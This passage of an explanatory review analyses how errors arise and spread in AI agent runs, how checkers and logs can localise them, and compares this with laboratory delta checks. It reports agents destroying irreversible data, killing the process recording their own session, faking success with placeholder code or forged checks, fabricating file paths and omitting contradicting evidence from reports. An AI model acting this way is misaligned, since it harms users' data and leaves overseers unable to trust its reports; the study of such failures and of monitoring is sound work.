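The researchers conclude that reasoning and planning start failures, while faulty actions are mostly symptoms. Of the first mistakes, 46 per cent were in reasoning or planning and 24 per cent in action, which supports this. But action mistakes are so common that they are still the largest single source of fresh mistakes, meaning those not inherited from an earlier one. Treating every invalid command as a symptom will therefore miss many starting points. The division between fresh and inherited mistakes is somewhat uncertain, because a second Gemini model agreed only moderately well with the first (kappa 0.64), and two models from the same family may make the same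 errors.

Mistakes inherited from earlier steps became more common as runs went on. New mistakes made up 58 per cent of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39 per cent in the last third, so a person who starts reading at the end will mostly find the consequences of earlier mistakes.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

Agents still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs with a marked first mistake. In 38.5 per cent of these runs, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When agents did notice, they usually did so because the environment had printed an error message. They caught the mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. Rahman and colleagues describe the findings on recovery and noticing as directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

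The averages hide a large difference between software repair and terminal tasks. In software repair, the agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76 per cent of cases but solved the task in 72 per cent. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent. The researchers attribute this difference to feedback. A software repository often has tests that show whether the code works, so an agent can fix a mistake without understanding that it made one. In a terminal, an error message may show that something is wrong but not whether the next attempt has fixed it.

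That explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, so errors in the terminal tasks may have been harder to recover from for other reasons. Noticing the error made little difference within each kind of work. In software repair, 76 per cent of agents recovered whether or not they had noticed it. In terminal tasks, 18 per cent of those that noticed recovered, compared with 16 per cent of those that did not. When all the runs are pooled, noticing appears to make recovery less likely, because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where few agents recovered.

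Making agents more self-critical may not be enough to keep early errors out of the final result. An agent that writes "that was wrong" in its reasoning still has to find out what the wrong step changed, undo those changes, and check the result.

### Damage in runs that passed

A run can also pass its final check after doing harm that the check does not cover. Rahman and colleagues searched all their runs for unsafe actions, first with a keyword scan and then with a language model that read the whole run. The main model confirmed 65 unsafe actions and classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75 per cent as irreversible. In 97 per cent, the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Most involved overwriting files, deleting data or destroying databases.

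In one case, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which contained the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished building the project, and the run counted as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

Such cases were rare among successful runs. Of roughly 1,150 solved runs, between 3 and 14 (at most about 1 per cent) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. Even 1 per cent is a lot for an action that nobody can undo. Step labels would not have caught most of the 65 unsafe actions, since 54 per cent of them occurred at steps that annotators had marked as correct. The labels record whether a step helps to solve the task, so deleting someone else's experiment to free up disk space can be marked as correct.

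The researchers also found agents that faked success, for example by writing placeholder code or forging a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. Unlike the council's €80, such a result looks right because the agent faked it.

### What step error rates can and cannot predict

Labels on every step in the software and terminal runs make it possible to compare error rates after correct and wrong steps. In software repair, 3.0 per cent of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

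These rates define a simple chain, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous step was correct. The average software run had about 28 steps. If the first step has the same 3 per cent risk as a step that follows a correct one, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.97²⁸ ≈ 0.57

or 57 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula for the number of steps H after which a share s of runs is still free of mistakes, if each step is correct with probability p:

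H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.97 and s = 0.5, H is about 23 steps. Halving the error rate per step from 3 to 1.5 per cent doubles H to about 46. So a small improvement per step allows much longer error-free runs, but a long enough run will still contain a mistake.

The chain predicts too many runs with mistakes. Annotators marked at least one mistake in 259 of the 565 software runs, or 46 per cent. For terminal tasks, the same calculation with 31 steps predicts mistakes in 82 per cent of runs, whereas the actual share was 45 per cent. Part of the gap comes from differences in run length, but mistakes also cluster, with a dozen in some tasks and none in easier ones.

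Clustering also makes a mistake seem more likely to cause others than it is. Rahman and colleagues report that in software repair, a step is 13.7 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. But every step that follows a wrong one comes from a run with at least one mistake, whereas many of the steps that follow correct ones come from easy runs. In the software runs with at least one mistake, about one step in ten was wrong. If 40.4 per cent of the steps after a wrong one were wrong, about 7 per cent of those after a correct one must have been wrong too, which makes the ratio about 6. One mistake probably does lead to others, but the published ratio also reflects differences between tasks.

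The most important thing missing from the chain is the state of the run. After a wrong step, the next step is correct about 60 per cent of the time, and in the chain this counts as a return to normal. In the council's run, the agent's notes were wrong from step 3 to the end, yet most of the steps after step 3 were correct on their own. In the chain, only about 5 per cent of steps late in a software run are wrong, whether or not an earlier mistake has already ruined the result.

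In 84.1 per cent of real failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct on its own, though one of the paper's figures gives 83.5 per cent. A checker that reads only the last step would miss about five failures in six. Most steps in a failed run are correct, so this doesn't mean that agents are especially good at producing clean endings. Based on the paper's counts of wrong steps and its average run lengths, about 90 per cent of steps are correct in software runs with a mistake and 78 per cent in terminal runs. The last step was correct in 71 per cent of the software runs and 88 per cent of the terminal runs. So in software repair the last step was wrong more often than a typical one, perhaps because that is where the agent submits its faulty fix.

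In about 43 per cent of failed runs, the annotators found no single first mistake. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as failures that built up gradually through several weak decisions. That is probably true of many of them, but their definition counts a step as a mistake only if the agent could have known better, so a run can also fail without containing any mistake. If the council's agent had read the misplaced column, divided by residents straight away and never opened the minutes, every step would have been reasonable and the answer would still have been €80, because the error was already in the accounts file. The published labels do not show how many of the 588 runs in this group failed this way.

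### Do a model's own errors cause new ones?

One error might also lead to the next because a language model produces each step from the text in its context, and in a long run much of that text is its own earlier output. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in that text make new errors more likely.

One experiment used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the failures were not just a constant error rate adding up over more turns.

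The decline might come only from the growing length of the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

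Bigger models still showed self-conditioning, and asking models to check their own answers did not fully remove it. Removing the earlier turns from the text helped. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models did not refer to their earlier answers when reasoning. The models' additional training with rewards for correct results may also have helped.

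Many agents now reason before they act, so this particular effect may matter less for them. But the evidence for that comes from one family of models doing sums, and an agent cannot always ignore its earlier work as those models did, because it needs to know which files it has changed and what it has already found. The researchers also report self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, including online shopping and research questions. The step rates from real agent runs don't show whether self-conditioning occurs there, because one wrong step can cause another without it. For example, an agent in the wrong directory will get its next command wrong because it is still in that directory.

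Even a model that shows no self-conditioning can carry an error forward. The experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that makes one mistake at turn 5 and none afterwards will still have the wrong total at turn 100, after 95 correct additions. Training agents to make fewer follow-on mistakes is worth doing, but it also makes early errors harder to detect, because follow-on mistakes are often the most visible sign of them.

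## What the later record can reveal about an early error

A checker can find an early error only if the error changed something in the checker's view, meaning the material it gets to read. This may be the final report, a list of tool calls or the complete trajectory. Some views contain too little evidence for any checker to identify where the error began. Even when the evidence is sufficient, the checker still has to notice it.

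### Two runs that look the same

Suppose the agent runs the council's task again, this time with the headings in order, and reads the right figure at step 3. At step 6 it reopens the file, reads the wrong column and overwrites its note with €4.16 million. The rest of the run is the same as before. A checker that gets only the final notes and the report receives the same text for both runs, so it can't tell that the error began at step 3 in the first run and at step 6 in the second.

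Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, state this condition formally. If V(τ) is the view of trajectory τ and ω(τ) is its origin, two runs a and b are ambiguous under that view when

V(τₐ) = V(τᵦ) and ω(τₐ) ≠ ω(τᵦ)

A method that uses only the view can't distinguish the two runs. If both are equally common, it will name the right origin at most half the time on average, and with k equally likely origins, at most 1/k of the time. This limit applies to any model, so raising it requires a different view. Similarly, a single haemoglobin result of 6.96 isn't enough to tell whether the patient is anaemic or infusion fluid diluted the sample.

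An error may still be detectable when it can't be localised. Both versions of the council's run end with €80, so anyone who knows the right answer can tell that both failed. Engineers make a similar distinction for discrete event systems, which change state through separate events. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) calls a fault undiagnosable if two endless paths produce the same observations and only one contains the fault. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) defines a further property, isolatability, which also requires the observations to reveal the type of fault within a bounded number of events.

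Even a log of the agent's actions may not be enough to detect an outcome-preserving fault. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must confirm a $49.99 charge before refunding it, but looks up a different charge for the same amount. A log that contains only the amount and the refund looks the same whichever charge the agent checked. The paper's benchmark therefore records the provenance of each fact, including which charge it describes.

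### Why later states hold less information

Information theory explains why the end of a run is often a poor place to look for its beginning. The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let E be whatever went wrong early on, and Xₜ the agent's notes after step t. If the agent computes its next notes from Xₜ alone, then

I(E; Xₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Xₜ)

By the data-processing inequality, calculation can preserve or destroy information about the error but cannot add any. When the agent divided €4.16 million by 52,000 residents, the result added no information about the misplaced column, and neither did the charts the agent drew afterwards.

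New information has to come from outside. If the agent also receives an observation O, the limit becomes

I(E; Xₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Xₜ) + I(E; O | Xₜ)

where the last term is what O reveals about the error to someone who already has the notes. The council's minutes were an observation of this kind. Neither €5.2 million nor €4.16 million looks suspicious alone, but together they show that something needs explaining. The agent then left the minutes out of its report, so the council never saw the two figures side by side.

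The inequality limits what the latest notes can contain, but not what a log of every step can, since that log still includes steps 3 and 14. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the same inequality to summaries that agents pass to one another. If Y is the correct answer, C the full context and M a summary computed from C, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), so an ideal reader does at least as well with the full context as with the summary. Real models aren't ideal readers and sometimes do better with less context.

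Agents lose information during normal operation. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, shortens tool results to fit a length limit and drops older turns. Information can also be lost when an agent gives part of the work to a helper, because the helper may not pass on something useful it computed.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured how errors became harder to catch in a chain of four agents with a check at each handover. The first check, which had access to the original claim, missed 24.6 per cent of errors. The second missed 48.3 per cent and the third 89.3 per cent, as the agents turned the claim into calculations and then into further text. If the checks missed errors independently, 10.6 per cent would have passed all three (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893). In fact, 16.2 per cent did, perhaps because an error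 that is hard to see at one check is also hard to see at the next.

### A wrong reference planted early

Zhu and Pu built their benchmark from pairs of runs that have different origins but end the same way. In each run, a system of components such as a planner, a memory and a language model has to update one record, for example a ticket or an order, and verify the change. In a faulty run, one component selects a valid reference to the wrong record. The error has no visible effect until a later component looks up the reference. A tool then successfully updates the wrong record, and a final check reports a mismatch.

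The collection contains 312 runs, made up of 96 correct runs and 108 pairs of faulty ones. The two runs in a pair have the same task, type of fault and outcome, but a different component introduced the wrong reference in each. The researchers planted every fault themselves, so they knew its exact origin without relying on anyone's judgement.

Five models tried to detect the faults and identify the step where each began. They saw each run in six views, from the complete record down to a bare outline of events. With the complete record, they detected faults with an F1 of 99.3 to 100 per cent (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one score). They identified the correct step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of faulty runs.

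Three of the reduced views kept details such as the type and status of each event but left out the content needed to trace the wrong reference. Two of these were limited to general fields from OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, which are standards for recording what software does. The F1 score for detection stayed between 99.5 and 100 per cent in all three, but no model identified the right origin step in more than 0.5 per cent of faulty runs. Between 97.9 and 99.0 per cent of the answers identified the step that updated the wrong record as the origin, though it was only a consequence of the fault.

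Detection was easy here because every faulty run ended with a check that reported the mismatch, which a silent failure lacks. The baseline for the F1 scores is also high, since a checker that called every run faulty would score 82 per cent on this mixture of runs.

The researchers divided the record into seven kinds of information and removed each in turn to find out which mattered. They used 216 of the runs, 144 of which were faulty. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models. For identity (who acted and in what role), the table compares two smaller views.

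| Information in the view | Origin step named correctly |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Everything except the content of decisions | 0% |
| Everything except provenance | 9.0–66.0% |
| Everything except links between events | 56.2–100% |
| Everything except tool inputs and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Everything except the verifier's evidence | 39.6–99.3% |
| Everything except the final status | 41.0–100% |
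| Only identity, decisions, provenance and verifier's evidence | 86.1–100% |
| Only decisions, provenance and verifier's evidence | 5.6–61.8% |
| Only tool inputs and state changes, verifier's evidence and final status | 0% |

Without the content of decisions, meaning which reference each component selected, the two runs in every pair become identical, so no guesser could average more than 50 per cent. In 98.1 per cent of their answers, the models named the later step that looked up the reference, where the fault first became visible. They scored zero because they did not guess between the possible origins.

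Less information sometimes gave better results. Qwen 3.7 Max identified the origin of the error in 40.3 per cent of faulty runs when given the complete record, but in at least 86.1 per cent when given only four of the seven kinds of information. An ideal reader would do at least as well with the complete record as with part of it. A developer deciding what to log should therefore keep as much as possible, but need not give all of it to the checker at once.

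Most of this evidence comes from one artificial kind of fault. Zhu and Pu repeated the main test on 25 runs in which a component accepted evidence without reconciling it. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 92 per cent of the origins when it had the full record and none when the content of decisions was left out.

### Admitting that the evidence fits two origins

When a run is ambiguous, the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would give this answer when two runs with different origins produced the same input. The instructions explicitly told the models to abstain in such cases, and a second version also told them to rule out other possible origins before answering.

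All five models abstained, or at least gave no valid origin, when the ambiguous record contained very little. The table shows the results for ambiguous records with a lot of detail that did not help to separate the two origins. Its last column covers detailed records that did identify one origin.

| Model | Unsupported answers, basic instructions | Unsupported answers, after ruling out alternatives | Needless abstentions, after ruling out alternatives |
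|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The contrast suggests that some models decide whether they can answer based on how complete a record looks. Logs from real runs are usually long and detailed, so this is a practical problem. Asking models to rule out alternatives helped three of them, but GPT-5.6 Sol then abstained on about a third of the cases it could have answered. A checker's confident answer is weak evidence that the record supports that answer, unless someone has tested the checker on ambiguous cases.

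### What a fuller log adds in real failures

The origin of a natural failure is often less clear than that of a planted fault. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, two of them made up of several agents, and recorded each component's inputs and outputs at every step. Earlier collections, including Who&When from Zhang's group, contained only the outputs. Chen's group estimates that at least 21 per cent of the 184 failures in Who&When cannot be reliably traced from outputs alone.

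Experts labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. They chose the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, so if a verifier should have caught an earlier mistake, they attributed the failure to the verifier. Their labels will therefore often come after the original mistake. The experts' initial step labels agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (on the same scale as kappa).

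Two automatic methods identified the step labelled as the error in 28 and 30 per cent of runs when they had the complete record, but in 16 and 17 per cent without the agents' inputs and the description of the task and system. The reported 76 per cent improvement is the relative increase from 17 to 30 per cent, a gain of 13 percentage points. The inputs mattered more than the description, presumably because one cannot tell from an output whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it.

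Even with complete records and the correct answer to each task, the better method was wrong about the step in 70 per cent of runs. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, early errors were the hardest to find. The method found 8 per cent of the labelled steps in the first third of these runs, 19 per cent in the middle third and 52 per cent in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning errors show only after later work fails, whereas late errors leave direct signs. The other two systems did not show this pattern.

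If a log fits two explanations, an investigator can get new evidence by rerunning part of the work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an investigator cannot tell from a finished transcript alone whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring a saved state from the middle of the run, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the agent continue.

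That works only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each and continued them with a fixed script instead of a model. In one version of the test, the five copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when the failure rate was 20 per cent. The saved state had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Restoring this position removed every difference. The final scores had matched even before this fix, so comparing outcomes would have missed the problem.

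### Evidence in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined how often failed runs contained evidence against the error that caused them. Their sample included 88 runs from Who&When and 7 from another public collection, MAD. Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including the origin, the symptom, and any earlier observation or message that contradicted the error. Each entry for a step had to point to a specific place in the log so that a reader could check it.

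In the Who&When runs, the error's origin came a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a median of 67 per cent of the run later. Across the whole sample, 42 per cent of origins were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and 26 per cent were fabrications. Some agents passed a made-up file path to a tool, which then reported success. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

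Evidence that contradicted the error appeared before the symptom in 68 runs, or 72 per cent. In 41 of them, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on unchanged. No agent therefore acted on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs, or 88 per cent. In one of these, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported that it had verified the gyms in question. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs, but those runs also failed.

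In 32 of the 68 runs, the contradicting evidence was already available when the error occurred, so the agent could have avoided it. In the other 36 runs, or 38 per cent of the whole sample, the contradiction first appeared after the error.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 per cent), and in 14 more an agent only expressed uncertainty. There was a response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, but none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the belief that had caused the trouble. Magentic-One, for example, often detected that it was in a loop, made a new plan, and then looped again.

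Every run in the sample failed, so these figures are limited evidence about agents in general. If a response had fully removed the wrong state, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The same selection inflates the 88 per cent. Suppose 1,000 runs contain contradicting evidence, agents act on it in 500 of them, and 450 of those 500 succeed. If all the runs with ignored evidence fail, there are 550 failures, and agents ignored the evidence in 91 per cent of them. An agent that uses evidence half the time could therefore produce a figure like the one Wang and colleagues found.

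The 72 per cent figure is more useful to someone designing a checker, because it describes what a second reader could have found in failed runs. But the annotator knew that each run had failed and was looking for contradictions, which are easier to see in hindsight. As with the origins, the study had no human agreement figure to compare with Claude's labels.

The amount of contradicting evidence also depends on the system. Such evidence was present in 90 per cent of the Magentic-One runs and 64 per cent of those by CaptainAgent, a system that assembles a new team for each task. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) found less such evidence in a different setting, where one agent could consult up to four others before assigning work. When the agent chose whom to consult, no evidence contradicted any of their responses in 73.2 per cent of tasks. That share fell to 48.8 per cent when it consulted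 all four.

### Why agents leave evidence unused

Other studies of failed runs also describe agents that saw evidence of an error and did not correct it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failures by twelve models and attributed 72 of them to mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 21 of the 100, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but made no correction in any of its four submissions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent trying to identify a molecule. The structure it proposed should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measurement showed three. The agent noted the difference and kept the structure as its answer.

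To tell whether an agent lacked evidence or failed to use it, researchers need to be able to calculate what every possible observation would show. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, created 60 artificial 20-gene networks, each with one hidden fault. Seven models could alter genes or signals, observe three traits, name the fault and then propose a way to restore the healthy traits.

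In 14 networks, only the true fault fitted the initial observation. In 39, other faults also fitted, but the available experiments could rule them out. In the remaining 7, the experiments could not rule out all of them. So 53 of the 60 faults were identifiable. The models still found the right fault about as rarely in the 39 networks (30 per cent) as in the 14 (31 per cent).

In networks where experiments could rule out at least one alternative, the models ran such an experiment in 91 per cent of sessions but named the right fault in only 30 per cent of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing the relevant result, so it had not come too late to use. A model could also repair a network without diagnosing the fault correctly. On the 20 networks of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored healthy traits every time but identified the fault in only 55 per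 cent of cases.

Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models recorded sessions with different amounts of help. When the models received two candidate faults and each fault's predicted result for every experiment, they chose correctly 88 to 100 per cent of the time, even though they had to find the decisive experiment in the log themselves. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent, so the hard part was working out what each fault predicted.

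At step 14, the council's agent would have had to do the same. If its figure was right and the minutes included bridges, the accounts should contain about €1.04 million of bridge spending. If it had used the wrong column, the figure in the next column should match the minutes. Either check would have taken one more look at the file. A checker might do better if it is told to make such predictions before it weighs the evidence, though the gene experiment tested only supplying the predictions.

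The models were also poor at recognising inconclusive results. When two faults predicted practically the same reading, most models chose the one whose prediction was numerically closer, and accuracy ranged from 30 to 53 per cent. Similarly, in the abstention test, several models named an origin that the record could not support.

### Which controls could have reached the errors

For each of the 95 failures, Wang and colleagues also recorded which controls would have seen the error and could have acted on the affected state, and marked one as the most direct.

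| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge of outputs and evidence | 70 runs (74%) | 11 runs |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
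| Rules for permitted actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Separation of trusted instructions from other data | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Saving and restoring earlier states | 1 (1%) | 0 |

Provenance was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because a rule against storing any claim without a source would have rejected the fabrications. That rule would not have helped the council's agent, whose wrong figure had a genuine source.

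Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it after the restoration. Saved states account for only one run in the table, presumably because saving a state does not reveal that anything is wrong.

The same model that labelled the errors also judged which controls might have worked, and nobody reran the agents with those controls in place. A person could read the same evidence as the independent judge, so the difference between the judge (74 per cent) and human review (33 per cent) shows how much the figures depend on definitions. The table is a reasonable guide to which controls to test first, but it doesn't include detection rates or false-alarm rates. The runs came from question answering and programming in closed environments,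 and the researchers excluded the longest logs.

### Crashes behind the benchmark labels

Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the Magentic-One runs ended the same way. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. The orchestrator crashed, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45 per cent) and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. This count does not depend on Claude's annotations. In 25 of the 26 runs, the harness supplied an answer. The benchmark's labels assign the error to the orchestrator in 4 of those 25 runs and to another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, in the other 21. *DoVer* (2025), an earlier re-examination of the same benchmark, also marked cases with errors from outside services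 and questioned some of the labels.

In some of the 21 runs, the label may point to a real mistake by the web-browsing agent that would have ruined the run even without the crash. But that mistake would not be decisive, because the content filter would have stopped the run even if the mistake had been corrected. On these runs, a checker that correctly identified the crash would score lower on the benchmark than one that had learned to blame the web-browsing agent.

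## Comparing a result with an earlier or reference result

When Mrs Okafor's blood reaches the laboratory under Mr Jansen's name, the potassium result looks ordinary for him. But if he also gave blood two days ago, the laboratory can compare the two results, which is called a delta check. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to a 1974 proposal for finding misidentified specimens. An agent's work allows similar comparisons if there is a suitable earlier or reference result.

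### From two results to an alert

The laboratory's computer looks up the patient's previous result for the same quantity and calculates the change:

D = (current − previous) / previous × 100%

It looks back only over a fixed time window, because a patient's real condition changes too. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, give three to seven days as the usual window for common blood tests. If D falls outside the limits for that quantity, the computer holds the result for a person to review. The reviewer may look for a treatment that explains the change, measure the sample again or ask for a new sample.

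With a longer window, more results have an earlier one to compare with, but the true value also has more time to change between the two. At the Barcelona hospital where Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro work, only 55 per cent of inpatients' potassium results had an earlier result, even with a one-year window.

One way to choose the limits is to look at how much patients' results usually change. The Barcelona researchers collected a year of consecutive results and put the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of D, so that one result in ten falls outside them. For potassium, the limits were −19 and +22 per cent.

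The other common way is to calculate how far apart two results from the same stable person should be. This distance is the reference change value:

RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

Each CV, or coefficient of variation, is a standard deviation expressed as a percentage of the mean. CVa is the scatter that the analyser adds when it measures the same material repeatedly, and CVi is a person's natural fluctuation around their own average. The factor √2 is included because both results vary. With a z of 1.96, 5 per cent of harmless changes will raise an alert, and with a z of 2.58, 1 per cent will.

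For potassium, Hong and colleagues use a CVa of 1.40 per cent and a CVi of 4.60 per cent, so

RCV = √2 × 1.96 × √(1.40² + 4.60²) ≈ 13.3%

Suppose Mr Jansen's last potassium was 4.0 millimoles per litre and the tube with Mrs Okafor's blood gives 4.8. The 20 per cent rise exceeds both the 13.3 per cent limit and the stricter 17.5 per cent limit for z = 2.58. The Barcelona limits would not flag it, and neither would the existing rule for inpatients at Hong's hospital in Seoul, which requires a change of 1.2 millimoles per litre.

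The reference change value works less well on hospital patients than this example suggests. When Hong and colleagues applied it to 491,699 pairs of inpatients' results, the stricter limit should have flagged about 1 per cent of pairs, but it flagged 9.3 per cent for potassium and 35.3 per cent for glucose. The hospital's existing rules flagged 1.8 and 2.5 per cent. The formula accounts for normal fluctuation, but inpatients' results also change because of illness and treatment. *The relationship between biological variation and delta check rules* (2020) similarly reports that a mathematical model predicted sensitivity well but underestimated false alarms in real patient data.

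Hong's group tried several ways to reduce the alerts. Ignoring pairs in which both results were within the normal range cut the potassium alerts to 5.2 per cent. But 4.0 and 4.8 are both normal, so this would also remove the alert about Mr Jansen. The group counted alerts without knowing which samples were wrong, so a lower count could mean fewer false alarms or more missed errors.

### Quantities that distinguish one person from another

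A delta check finds mix-ups best with a quantity that stays steady in each person but differs between people. The index of individuality measures this:

II = CVi / CVg

where CVg is the variation between people. A low index means that each person has a fairly distinctive level. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro cite 0.60 as the value below which a quantity is useful for finding misidentified samples.

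How much the index matters follows from a short calculation, if values have a normal distribution and the analyser's own scatter is small. Two results from one person differ with a standard deviation of √2 × CVi. After a mix-up this becomes √2 × √(CVi² + CVg²), which is larger by a factor of √(1 + 1/II²). With a limit that lets through 95 per cent of correct pairs, the share of mix-ups that the check catches is

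P(|Z| > 1.96 / √(1 + 1/II²))

where Z is a standard normal variable. This gives 57 per cent for an index of 0.3, 31 per cent for 0.6 and 17 per cent for 1.0. Even a good quantity misses many mix-ups, because plenty of people have similar values.

Studies of single quantities are about as discouraging. *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* evaluated delta check rules for 57 laboratory tests, using real and reshuffled pairs of results. Accuracy ranged from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.81.

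The Croatian recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work* name alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme, and mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average size of red blood cells, as good choices. A later set, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, advises laboratories to limit delta checks to tests that have a low index and that doctors order often. The second condition makes sense because a rarely ordered test seldom has a recent result to compare with.

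### What delta checks catch in practice

Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their limits on 43 reports their laboratory had identified as wrong. Infusion fluid had contaminated 31 of the samples, and 12 carried the wrong patient's label. Some reports lacked some of the quantities.

| Quantity | Contaminated samples caught | Mislabelled samples caught |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 21 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
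| Glucose | 21 of 31 | 3 of 12 |
| Haemoglobin | 17 of 30 | 6 of 12 |
| Creatinine | 15 of 31 | 10 of 12 |
| Albumin | 9 of 18 | 5 of 5 |
| MCV | 6 of 30 | 4 of 12 |

Potassium was the best single quantity overall, detecting 27 of 42 errors (64 per cent), but it was no better than chance at detecting mislabelling. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, detected most of the mislabelled samples. Glucose did well on contamination, presumably because many infusions contain it, but badly on mix-ups. A laboratory therefore has to decide which error it is looking for before it chooses which quantity to compare.

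The poor result for MCV is surprising, given its reputation. With only 12 cases, it could be chance. Some mix-ups may instead have affected the tube for the chemistry tests but not the one for the blood count.

Together, the limits for the first five quantities in the table caught all 43 errors. This perfect score has two weaknesses. Staff had found these errors in the first place by checking whether results were plausible, which includes comparing them with earlier ones. An error that nobody noticed could not enter the collection. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for the combination. Each quantity flags about 10 per cent of ordinary results, so if the five were independent, at least one would flag

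1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of ordinary samples. The true figure is probably lower, because a patient's results tend to change together, but it is still likely to be far more than staff could investigate.

Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, started with the alerts. Staff at 49 laboratories recorded what they did about 6,541 alerts and what they found. Some samples had raised several alerts, so these made up 4,505 episodes. Only 12 episodes (0.3 per cent) involved a mislabelled sample. Another 62 involved contamination, 51 involved clotting and 77 involved substances that interfered with the measurement. Testing problems of all kinds accounted for 234 episodes (5.2 per cent). Most of the rest had a medical explanation, such as a real change in the patient, a treatment or a transfusion. Laboratories released 55.8 per cent of the results without change or comment.

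The 12 mislabelled samples are probably an undercount. A delta check shows that two results disagree but not which one is wrong, and in the median laboratory, staff never went back to the previous specimen. In the American study by Grimm and colleagues, when a new blood group contradicted the one on file, the older result was correct only about half the time.

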